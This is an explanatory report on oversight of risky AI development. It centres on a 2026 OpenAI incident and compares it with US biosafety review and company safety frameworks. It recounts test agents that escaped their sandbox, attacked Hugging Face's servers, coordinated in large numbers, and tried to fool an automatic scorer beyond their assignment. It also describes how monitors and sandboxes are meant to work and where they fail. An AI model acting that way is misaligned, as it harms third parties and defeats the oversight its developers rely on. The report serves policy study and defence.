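# Deciding whether to build AI that might escape control: oversight boards, security review and the role of military and security officers

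## What is being decided, and who decides it

Companies that build advanced AI systems make formal go or no-go decisions about whether a project may start or move to its next stage. Most of these depend on money, quality and ordinary product safety. Some concern a rarer hazard, loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's instructions and the developer cannot promptly prevent or stop it. Making those decisions well requires settling who may approve a project, who may refuse it, and what evidence they need first. Nuclear weapons programmes, laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, particle physicists and space agencies have all faced similar problems. For AI, the practice is only a few years old, and much of the current argument about it stems from an incident in July 2026.

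### The Hugging Face incident

That month OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well two of its models could break into computer systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to its technical report on the incident. The models ran as agents, meaning that software let them use tools and take many steps on their own to finish a task. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have. It believed that it had cut the test environment off from the internet, but the agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

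| Date, 2026 | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team notices, but the leaders who handle the July response do not know of the message traffic |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which responders trace to a hacking test | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
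| 4–7 July | Agent activity knocks out an internal service, and responders find signs of a serious compromise | OpenAI takes the service offline, makes repairs and resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | No one at OpenAI responds |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and cuts off access |
| 16 July | Agents are at work inside OpenAI's own research network | Hugging Face announces the attack publicly |
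| 19–21 July | An OpenAI security alert flags unusual activity | OpenAI starts stopping the runs, connects them to the attack, tells Hugging Face and goes public |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder, told an audience in Helsinki that his security team saw many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy, and soon concluded that no ordinary human attacker was behind them (ETN, *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*). When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it still did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came three days later.

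The best independent evidence on the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

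The investigators concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the assignment, but they joined in anyway. OpenAI's version of the test never included the check they were trying to defeat.

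METR's inquiry had a narrow scope. OpenAI chose the dates, both sides agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The inquiry did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or of OpenAI's own investigation. METR relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and it said these agents were often unreliable. So outsiders have examined the numbers above, but the account of who knew what and who let the runs continue comes from OpenAI.

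In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", admitted that it should have responded sooner to some early signs, and promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

### Why release is too late

No one at OpenAI was deciding whether to release a model when any of this happened. The prototype behind most of the activity was never going to be released publicly, so a rule requiring review only at launch would not have covered it.

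The tests also helped prepare for release decisions. OpenAI runs them to find out what a model can do and which safeguards it will need. Measuring full ability meant removing safeguards, so running the tests was dangerous and called for a separate decision.

OpenAI has since estimated that using ChatGPT's public setup and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during these tests more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Both estimates are retrospective and come from the company itself, so they deserve some discount. But if they are roughly right, OpenAI already had strong protections for its public products and had not applied them to these tests.

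An approval step would have helped if it had made whoever was deciding look at information that at least one team already had. That information bore on two important choices by OpenAI staff, to let a run continue in June and to restart testing on 7 July. Approval from someone without it would have changed nothing in July, because the people who restarted testing thought they had fixed the problem. There is therefore some merit in the argument that the remedy is better engineering rather than another approval step.

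### Four moments of choice

A developer faces at least four separate go or no-go decisions over the life of a system:

- Starting a project. The developer commits people, money and computing power to a system of a certain kind. There is no model to test yet, so a reviewer can judge only the plans. Refusal is cheapest here.
- Continuing training. A model's abilities change as training goes on, so an approval given at the start goes stale. Tests of an unfinished model belong here too, since a test with tools lets the model act. The June and July choices at OpenAI were of this kind.
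- Internal deployment. The developer's own staff and systems begin to use the model for real work, such as writing the company's code. The model may gain access to sensitive systems before anyone outside knows that it exists.
- External release. Customers or the public get access. A company can withdraw a service that it runs on its own computers. It cannot recall a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone may have kept a copy.

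OpenAI has moved towards a similar division. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model advances. The research stage covers the first two moments in the list. In September, OpenAI had already argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI hopes these documents will grow into safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

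The danger can be greater at an earlier moment than at a later one. A model tested with its safeguards off, for example, may be more dangerous than the same model released with them on. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's post explaining a temporary pause in some training, gives the general reason: the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

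### Four parties and their stakes

The scientific lead, such as a chief scientist or laboratory director, is responsible for the project's technical success. Going ahead brings this person results, reputation and perhaps a lead over competitors. Caution has visible drawbacks. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new controls, and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing being monitored. The scientific lead usually understands the system best but also has the most to gain from approval, which is the basic reason for involving other people in the decision.

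The security director protects the project's secrets, systems and staff, and often has to contain the AI as well. The director gets little credit when a model succeeds and much of the blame when one escapes, which should encourage caution, but not reliably. On 27 June, the on-call response staff advised letting the run continue. People who handle alerts all day learn that most are harmless, and stopping a colleague's experiment over a false alarm has downsides too.

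An oversight board sits outside the project team, reviews its decisions, and may advise on them or block them. Two OpenAI bodies do some of this work: the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews risks inside the company, and the Safety and Security Committee of the company's board of directors. Members of such bodies have a smaller stake in any one project than its leader does, but company directors still have a stake in commercial success, and a member who refuses too often may lose influence. An oversight board also depends on the project team for information. If a board had met on 7 July and heard only from the incident response leaders, it would not have learned about the agents' message traffic.

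A successful project could give the state economic strength and military and intelligence capabilities, but the state also answers to the people a failure would harm. These interests lead different parts of government to want different things. After the summer's incidents, some American lawmakers pushed for an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article carried by the Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), and California later sued OpenAI. A defence ministry might conclude from the same test results that the model is good at breaking into computers, and want it finished.

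Hugging Face is not on this list. It bore much of the harm and had no say in whether the tests went ahead, and most future victims will be in the same position. Of the four parties, only the state has a general duty to them.

### Three meanings of "security"

People in these discussions use "security" for three different aims. Two people can agree that security comes first and then recommend opposite decisions.

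The oldest sense of "security" is keeping secrets in. The adversary is a spy, thief or disloyal employee who might take the model's weights or the methods used to build it. Protections include locks, background checks and compartmentalisation, which gives each worker only the information their task requires.

Preventing an AI system from escaping is a newer security problem than preventing its theft, because the threat comes from the system being built. Protections against theft may not prevent an escape. OpenAI used "security" in this newer sense in August, when it described security measures as those that "limit what AI systems can access or affect".

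Protecting the nation is the broadest aim. It covers defence against foreign attack, and often the belief that the country must get a powerful technology before its rivals do. That belief is an argument for going ahead quickly.

Secrecy can protect sensitive information but also keep it from people who need it. The late-May observation did not reach the right leaders, and although OpenAI has not blamed secrecy rules for this, strict compartmentalisation would make such gaps routine. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI also limited how many verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning METR could publish. METR judged that, beyond what it noted, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions.

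A related conflict slowed the investigation at Hugging Face. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack records with leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards, which are meant to keep hacking skills from criminals, could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so they blocked the staff. The company finished the work on its own computers with GLM-5.2, a model with freely downloadable weights.

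### Judging that a system is "potentially uncontrollable"

The July incident meets the definition of loss of control, though in a mild form. The agents acted outside their instructions, and OpenAI did not promptly stop them. But the main failure was that the right people did not know what was happening. Once OpenAI understood, it began shutting down the runs. A more serious case would be one in which a developer notices the problem and tries to stop the system but cannot. OpenAI seems to be making this distinction when it says models are approaching a level of capability that could allow "real loss of control".

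The breadth of the term affects any count of incidents. California's complaint cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI said it had lost control of agents during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed attacks.

"Potentially uncontrollable" is a forecast about a system that no one fully understands, so a decision-maker has to act before the evidence is complete. OpenAI did this on 7 August, after a few days of tests on Astra, a model then in development. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the level at which its own rules require stronger protection. It acted on that possibility without having shown that Astra had the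 ability.

A simple calculation shows why someone might choose that standard. Suppose that pausing causes a loss D, that going ahead carries a probability p of an accident causing a loss L, and that pausing would remove this risk. Going ahead is then worse on average whenever p × L is greater than D. If the accident would do a thousand times as much harm as the delay, a probability above one in a thousand justifies the pause, and a few days of testing can hardly distinguish one in a thousand from one in ten thousand. But no one can prove an ambitious project harmless, so a board that applied the standard everywhere would never approve one.

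Some well-placed people think the danger is overstated. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said in November that the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI was "close to zero", according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). He also defended open models as part of the answer to the industry's risks. Hugging Face's business is hosting such models, but it was also the company that the agents attacked, and Delangue had called the attack unprecedented.

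Several facts support his side. The agents were cheating on an exam, many of them on questions with no answer, and the cheating did not raise their scores. They got in one another's way, and some refused to take part. According to Wolf, they stole no critical data. Breakouts were also uncommon that summer. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that in every other recently disclosed case, the model had been given internet access, on purpose or by accident.

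California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, takes the danger seriously, but in a statement included in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he dismissed talk of rogue AI as science fiction and blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. Both could be right, because even if the whole industry shares a technical problem, each company still decides how much risk to take while it remains unsolved.

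At the other end, one of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. The evidence from July shows that agents can leave an environment their developer believed was closed, and can cooperate on a large scale once out. It doesn't show how often such events lead to catastrophe, so it can't settle the disagreement between this writer and Delangue. A company can decide who may stop a test without knowing how often that happens. Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion without any catastrophe, and the on-call staff on 27 June would have needed a clear rule for halting the run even if Delangue's estimate is right.

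## Choosing which projects need review before they start

Most research needs no higher approval. If an institution sent every project to a senior board, the board would soon start skimming the proposals, so someone has to pick out the few that need closer review. American biologists and their funders have been doing this since 1974, under seven different arrangements.

| Arrangement | What triggered review | Who referred the project | Who decided | Privately funded work |
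|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium letter, 1974 | Two listed types of gene-splicing experiment | The scientist | The scientist, by holding off | Covered, but voluntary |
| NIH guidelines, from 1976 | The type of experiment | The scientist | A local committee, or NIH for the riskiest work | Covered only at institutions with NIH money |
| H5N1 papers, 2011–12 | Finished papers on their way to publication | The US government | Journals and authors, on a federal board's advice | No rule |
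| Funding pause, 2014 | Work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses worse | Funding agencies | The US government, for the whole category | Not covered |
| P3CO framework, 2017 | Work "reasonably anticipated" to involve enhanced pandemic pathogens | The funding agency | The same agency, on its department's advice | Not covered |
| 2024 policy | Two categories of risky research | The scientist and the institution | The funding agency, after departmental review of the riskier category | Duties fell on institutions with federal money |
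| 2026 policy | Seven dangerous outcomes | The scientist, the institution and the agency | The funding agency, on one outside body's advice | Institutions with federal money must report it |

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result inside bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to *Science* by Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", much as OpenAI did over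 Astra in 2026.

A biologist could tell from an experiment's plan whether it was on the list, without estimating any probabilities. Scientists applied the test to their own work, and nobody checked. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but all of them complied.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present, to decide whether to lift the moratorium. Most agreed that the work should resume under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, issued the guidelines in July 1976. They set a required level of containment for each type of experiment, from ordinary laboratory practice up to airlocks and showers on exit. Riskier experiments also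 needed weakened bacteria. At the middle of three levels of weakening, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

The guidelines divide decisions among several levels. Local biosafety committees, which must include at least two members from outside the institution, handle most of the work that needs approval. A few kinds of experiment go to a higher level. Deliberately transferring drug resistance to bacteria, for example, requires the NIH director's approval. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, a national body like the one the 1974 letter had requested, guided the system. In 2019 NIH ended the committee's review of individual gene therapy trials, renamed the committee and broadened its advisory role. A separate American rule leaves decisions on certain hazardous experiments to the president.

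NIH funded the vast majority of this research and could withhold its money, which made compliance much easier to get. The guidelines could also be amended, and within a few years experience had shown that the dangers were minimal. So Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can pause, sort their experiments and restart without losing much time, but weaker evidence that the method would work against a serious hazard, since this one turned out to be small.

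NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the guidelines with a version that covers all biohazards, not only modified genes, and requires less paperwork for low-risk work. The new version would apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, no matter who funds the project. Institutions that receive no NIH money would still not be covered.

### The H5N1 papers

In the bird flu dispute of 2011 and 2012, review came after the experiments. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had altered H5N1 flu to pass through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. NIH had funded both teams, but no federal rule had called for a special review of the danger before they began. The government consulted its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) only when the papers were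 on their way to publication in *Science* and *Nature*.

The board first recommended unanimously that the journals leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. In March 2012, after reading revised papers and hearing more from the researchers, it voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months.

The altered viruses already existed when the board met. Its members could influence who read about them, but withholding a method does not prevent a laboratory accident. The 12 to 6 vote also suggests that informed people can read the same documents and disagree, which is another reason to debate an experiment before it begins.

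In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent department of NIH, moved the review ahead of the funding decision. But its new rule covered only proposals that might make H5N1 spread among mammals through respiratory droplets, so it would have applied to the two disputed projects and very few others.

### The 2014 pause and the P3CO framework

Two accidents in the summer of 2014 widened the debate. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) mistakenly sent live anthrax to another laboratory, and researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found forgotten smallpox vials in a cold room. That October the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new or stronger abilities. The pause covered experiments that researchers expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful.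 NIH identified 21 affected projects, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress.

An agency could lift its pause by adopting a review process that met White House guidance. HHS did so in December 2017 with the P3CO (potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight) framework. HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) covered a pathogen only if it was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and if someone had enhanced it. It exempted natural viruses, surveillance work and vaccine production.

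The funding agency first checked that a proposal was good science. It then asked whether the project was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced pathogen. If the agency thought so, it referred the proposal to a departmental group, which applied eight criteria and sent back a recommendation. The agency then made the final decision on funding.

HHS's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* lists only four projects that went through this review. Two were flu projects that fell under the 2014 pause. The review group approved them with changes, and funding became available again in 2019. NIH funded only the part of the third project, referred in 2019, that didn't involve enhanced pathogens, and it funded none of the fourth, referred in 2024. GAO says the group accepted the third project with extra precautions, but HHS says the group rejected the enhanced-pathogen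 part as proposed.

So the reviewers were not approving every project they saw. If the framework was missing dangerous work, that was probably happening earlier, when projects were being referred for review.

### From the 2024 policy to the 2026 ban

In January 2023 NSABB asked for a wider definition. In a draft report, it warned that agencies could overlook some dangerous research if the definition covered only "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent pathogens, as the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus* reported. The government's 2024 policy lowered that threshold and merged the framework with the rules on dual-use research, whose results can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. Scientists would assess their own projects first, their institutions would check the assessments, and projects in the riskier of two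 categories would go on to departmental review.

This policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace the policy (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The office missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay. Meanwhile, the order had suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research, and NIH had begun terminating or suspending projects.

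The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include a pathogen spreading more easily, resistance to treatment and the revival of an extinct pathogen. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomes the ban, which he reads as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

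Projects that only might produce one of these outcomes can still get money after review:

- The scientist states in writing whether the project could meet the definition, and an official at the institution certifies the application.
- If it could, a committee at the institution weighs the risks and benefits with the scientist. The committee has at least five members, none with a conflict of interest.
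- The funding agency checks these statements and looks for risky projects that the scientists missed.
- A single outside body for the whole government makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the agency decides.

If the work later appears to meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop it immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours.

Much of this system is still being set up. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to form their committees, and the 2025 suspension stays in force until the agencies have issued guidance and the review bodies exist. The policy places few requirements on private research. An institution that takes federal money must report its privately funded work of this kind once a year, but the policy only encourages everyone else to follow similar procedures. A ban covering all American laboratories would need a new law. In mid-November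 2026, the law firm Jones Day (2026) still listed action on private research as something an interagency group would explore.

### How risky projects escape review

A definition can be too narrow even when people apply it honestly. NIH funded a project by EcoHealth Alliance, a research group, on SARS-like viruses from bats. NIH officials told GAO that the project fell outside the P3CO framework because nobody had shown that these viruses infected humans. The researchers then reported that they had built hybrid viruses. NIH looked more closely only after the hybrids existed, when it recognised a risk and added a condition that the researchers stop if the hybrids grew much faster.

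Lists of named pathogens have a similar weakness. In 2021, the CDC added hybrids of the original SARS virus and the COVID-19 virus to its list of regulated agents. The next year, Boston University researchers posted work on a hybrid of two COVID-19 strains, which the new entry did not cover.

Self-referral is harder to fix with better wording, because a scientist can keep a project out of review by deciding that it doesn't qualify. The CDC learned of the planned hybrid experiments in 2021 only because an official at the institution volunteered the information. Even an honest scientist had little guidance, because HHS never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people might read it as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". NIH officials said the criteria were well defined, but NIH's infectious disease institute had written its own guidance telling staff to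 refer borderline cases.

That institute referred every project that GAO found in the P3CO system and, as the funder, also made the final decision on each. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) had encouraged, but not required, agencies to put oversight in offices that did not report to the head of the unit proposing the funding. The institute did use a committee as well as the officer in charge of the grant, and it wrote the reviewers' recommendations into the two awards that GAO examined. GAO's complaints were about the undefined trigger for review and the secrecy around the reviewers. HHS kept the reviewers anonymous partly because staff had received threats.

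Four referrals in about seven years could mean that very little American research was this dangerous, or that the agencies missed most of the research that was. To find out which, someone has to inspect projects that were never referred.

The 2026 policy allows for this by letting its outside body audit up to 25 per cent of the statements in which scientists say that their work is not covered. A deliberately false statement can cost up to five years of federal funding. If the body audits the full quarter at random and always recognises a mistake, it has a one in four chance of finding any particular project that should have gone to review. If there are three such projects, its chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58 per cent. That is probably enough to deter a careful institution from cheating, but the audits would still miss most honest errors.

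### The scientists' reply

Many researchers think vague rules do more damage than the experiments they cover. When the 2026 policy came out, the American Society for Microbiology said the policy's broad categories would impede the country's ability to deal with infectious disease. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. The society represents the people whose research is at stake, but its objection may still be right.

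The two flu projects from the 2014 pause are good evidence for this view. Their enhancement experiments were halted for more than four years, and reviewers then found them acceptable and saw no equally effective, safer way to answer the same questions. The CDC faced a related problem during the pandemic. It could have regulated risky COVID-19 research by listing the virus, but laboratories would then have had to report every positive patient sample, and only registered laboratories could have worked on treatments. The law allowed exemptions of no more than 60 days, and the CDC decided not to list the virus.

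The 2026 policy clarifies that an outcome is "potential" if experts would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood, which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Other parts are very loose. "Significant negative societal consequences" can include combined losses to farming, tourism, hunting and fishing, so a cautious university lawyer could interpret the phrase to cover a lot of ordinary virology.

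These complaints are stronger objections to bans and open-ended pauses than to referral. Sending four projects to a committee in seven years cannot have held back much science, but stopping 21 at once, with no date for a decision, plausibly did. A broad trigger is tolerable if it leads to a quick review, but much less so if it leads straight to a ban.

### Putting the P3CO questions to an AI training run

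Suppose an AI company proposes three months of reinforcement learning to make a model better at long programming tasks. The model will run its own code, and some exercises will involve breaking into test computers.

The project first has to trigger a review. A virologist usually names the virus and the intended change, but this company wants an AI that programs better, and the AI might also become good at escaping from test environments. The staff could truthfully say that they aren't trying to build something dangerous. The 2026 wording works better here because "a substantial risk of achieving" a dangerous outcome covers results that nobody intended. AI developers try to catch such results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which they must strengthen safeguards or halt.

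If the run does go to review, the eight P3CO criteria transfer unevenly.

| P3CO question | Does it transfer? | For this training run |
|---|---|---|
| Have independent experts found the science sound? | Yes | Experts outside the team check the plan, including whether the model can actually solve the exercises |
| Could the pathogen plausibly cause a future pandemic? | No | There is no natural threat to study |
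| Do the benefits to society justify the risks? | Partly | The company's revenue is not a benefit to society, and estimates of the risk are poor |
| Is there an equally effective but safer method? | Yes | A smaller model or a better-sealed network might do |
| Can the team work safely and respond quickly? | Yes | Reviewers look at past alerts, response times and who can halt the run |
| Will the team communicate its results responsibly? | Partly | The company settles in advance who gets the weights and who hears about an escape |
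| Does the funding allow continuing oversight? | No | The company pays for itself, so there is no grant to attach conditions to |
| Is the work ethically justifiable? | Yes, but it settles little | Outsiders who might be harmed have not agreed to the risk |

The pandemic question presumably exists because studying a threat that might arise naturally can help people prepare for it. The closest argument an AI company could make is that a competitor will soon build the same system. Every developer can make that argument by pointing to the others, so a board that accepted it would approve every project.

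The question about safer methods is the most useful of the eight, but a project team can nearly always get around the words "equally effective" by saying that the safer version would teach it less. That was OpenAI's reason for switching off safeguards in its July tests. A board should therefore ask how much less the team would learn, and whether the missing information would change any decision.

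Under the HHS framework, failing one criterion was enough for reviewers to recommend against funding. If a board had applied that rule to OpenAI's tests in the second week of July, it should have stopped them over the question about responding quickly, because the breakout of 8 July had gone unanswered.

A company could replace grant conditions by releasing computing power in stages, with a review before each stage. Self-referral is harder to replace, because an AI company acts as scientist, institution and funder. The company could let its security director refer a run for review without the scientific lead's agreement, and have someone outside the project check a random sample of the runs that nobody referred. Neither of these two checks requires a new law or agreement on how dangerous the models are.

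## Setting the decision points and the evidence each requires

Once a project has gone to review, the reviewers need to know when they will decide and what the team has to show them. "Is it safe to go on?" is too vague to answer, because it leaves open which version of the model, with which tools, and for how long. For a three-month training run, a company could replace it with narrower questions:

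- Before the first day, has the team shown that the test network is closed and that someone will answer the alerts?
- Every two weeks, or sooner if the model's hacking ability jumps, does the monitoring still work on the newer version?
- Before staff use the model for real work, how does it behave with real permissions?
- Before customers get it, do the safeguards hold when people try hard to defeat them?

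An approval should cover one version of the model with a fixed set of tools, and it should lapse when either changes. The company also has to decide in advance what happens if the evidence is late, because the deadline isn't binding if the run continues anyway.

In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller ones to see how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Small runs provide evidence with less compute and can do less damage. But they can't reveal an ability that appears only at the larger scale, so a big run also needs its own stopping points.

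### OpenAI's three stages

The scheme OpenAI published in November 2026 combines four kinds of protection: training the model to behave as intended (alignment), confining it to a sealed environment (sandboxing), blocking particular actions, and monitoring for bad behaviour. OpenAI relies on different protections at different stages.

In the research stage, safety depends mainly on containment, since nobody can yet count on an unfinished model to behave safely. According to IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, OpenAI now trains frontier models in environments that have no live internet connection and are surrounded by several layers of barriers. The company concluded from the Hugging Face incident that a sandbox alone cannot hold a highly capable model. It got further evidence on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained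 limited access to the outside.

Containment has to loosen at internal deployment, because staff can do little with a model that can't reach anything. Employees can give it access to the wider internet, their Slack messages, and the company's code and infrastructure. OpenAI therefore relies more on alignment and real-time monitoring, especially for attempts to get around restrictions or send sensitive data out. Reviewers need different evidence at this point, because knowing that the sandbox held is of little help in judging a model that is about to leave it.

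External deployment adds a very large number of users, some of whom want to misuse the model, so the company has to test its safeguards against people as well as against the model. The blogger thezvi recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that before releasing two GPT-6.2 models in November, OpenAI found that users could more easily talk them out of refusing dangerous requests, and it adjusted what they would refuse.

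OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how the company's Safety Advisory Group reviews a model before release. The group reads one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work, judges the remaining risk, and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders.

The first two stages can overlap, because a model still in training may already be producing data for another model or grading that model's answers. If the model in training is misaligned, the misalignment can spread to the other model before anyone has approved the first for internal use.

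### Safety documents for a training run

OpenAI's September proposal would require safety documents before a frontier training run continues, but it covers only reinforcement learning. In such training, a model learns to cheat if cheating succeeds, and it often has access to tools.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out much of what a training team would have to do:

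- Check the training tasks, partly by hand, and penalise the model for exploiting flaws in them.
- Keep the automatic graders from seeing the model's written reasoning. A model that earns rewards for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide the harmful kind.
- Track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and fix a level at which this blocks the run.
- Attack the sandboxes with recent versions of the model itself, after a safety analysis, and attack every service that the model could touch.
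- Store records of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them, and run live monitoring that can pause the run.

It would have been hard to satisfy the first item with the July tests, because many of the tasks were impossible. The test for the fourth item needs its own approval, because the team has to let a model try to break out to learn whether it can.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the documents, and any one of them could veto the run. The leaders of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to do the work early, but it could also encourage them to make the case look better than it is.

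### Three companies' frameworks

A company evaluates its model at each of these stages, and its safety framework is supposed to determine how it responds to the results, mostly through capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two. OpenAI will not release a model with "High" ability in a tracked field, such as hacking or biological weapons, until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At "Critical", it requires such safeguards during development too, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

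Google DeepMind sets critical capability levels and tests for earlier signs that a model is approaching one. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison posted on LessWrong, quotes the lab's rule that when a model reaches an alert threshold, company councils review and approve a response plan. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) relies more on Risk Reports and a roadmap of planned safety work.

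| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 |
| What triggers a decision | High or Critical ability in a tracked field | The policy's schedule for Risk Reports | An alert threshold |
| What counts as evidence | Reports on abilities and on safeguards | Risk Reports, with provision for outside review | Test results and a response plan |
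| If safeguards are not ready | No release at High; at Critical, safeguards needed to continue development | No unconditional pause; some commitments depend on competitors | The response plan may put work on hold |

A company can still release a model that crosses a risk threshold. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra although it had rated the model Critical for hacking and High for biological and chemical dangers. It was also the first model OpenAI released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. The decision depended on whether the safeguards were good enough, which is a matter of judgement.

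None of those three ratings measures loss of control directly. A model that hacks well could escape more easily, but the rating doesn't measure whether it would try. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, includes estimates of the probability and severity of harm from loss of control. The company says its approach there is at an early stage.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have since proposed thresholds that all developers would share. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed each one. OpenAI favours setting the thresholds by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

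Perplexity is easy to compute and gives a single number, so a company could set a limit before it started training. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories would find it hard to compare their figures and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at hacking without crossing the limit. A company might use perplexity to schedule a review, but it is a poor substitute for the tests that reviewers need.

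### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, tied each level of capability to a set of protections. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not implement the protections before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outpaced safety measures.

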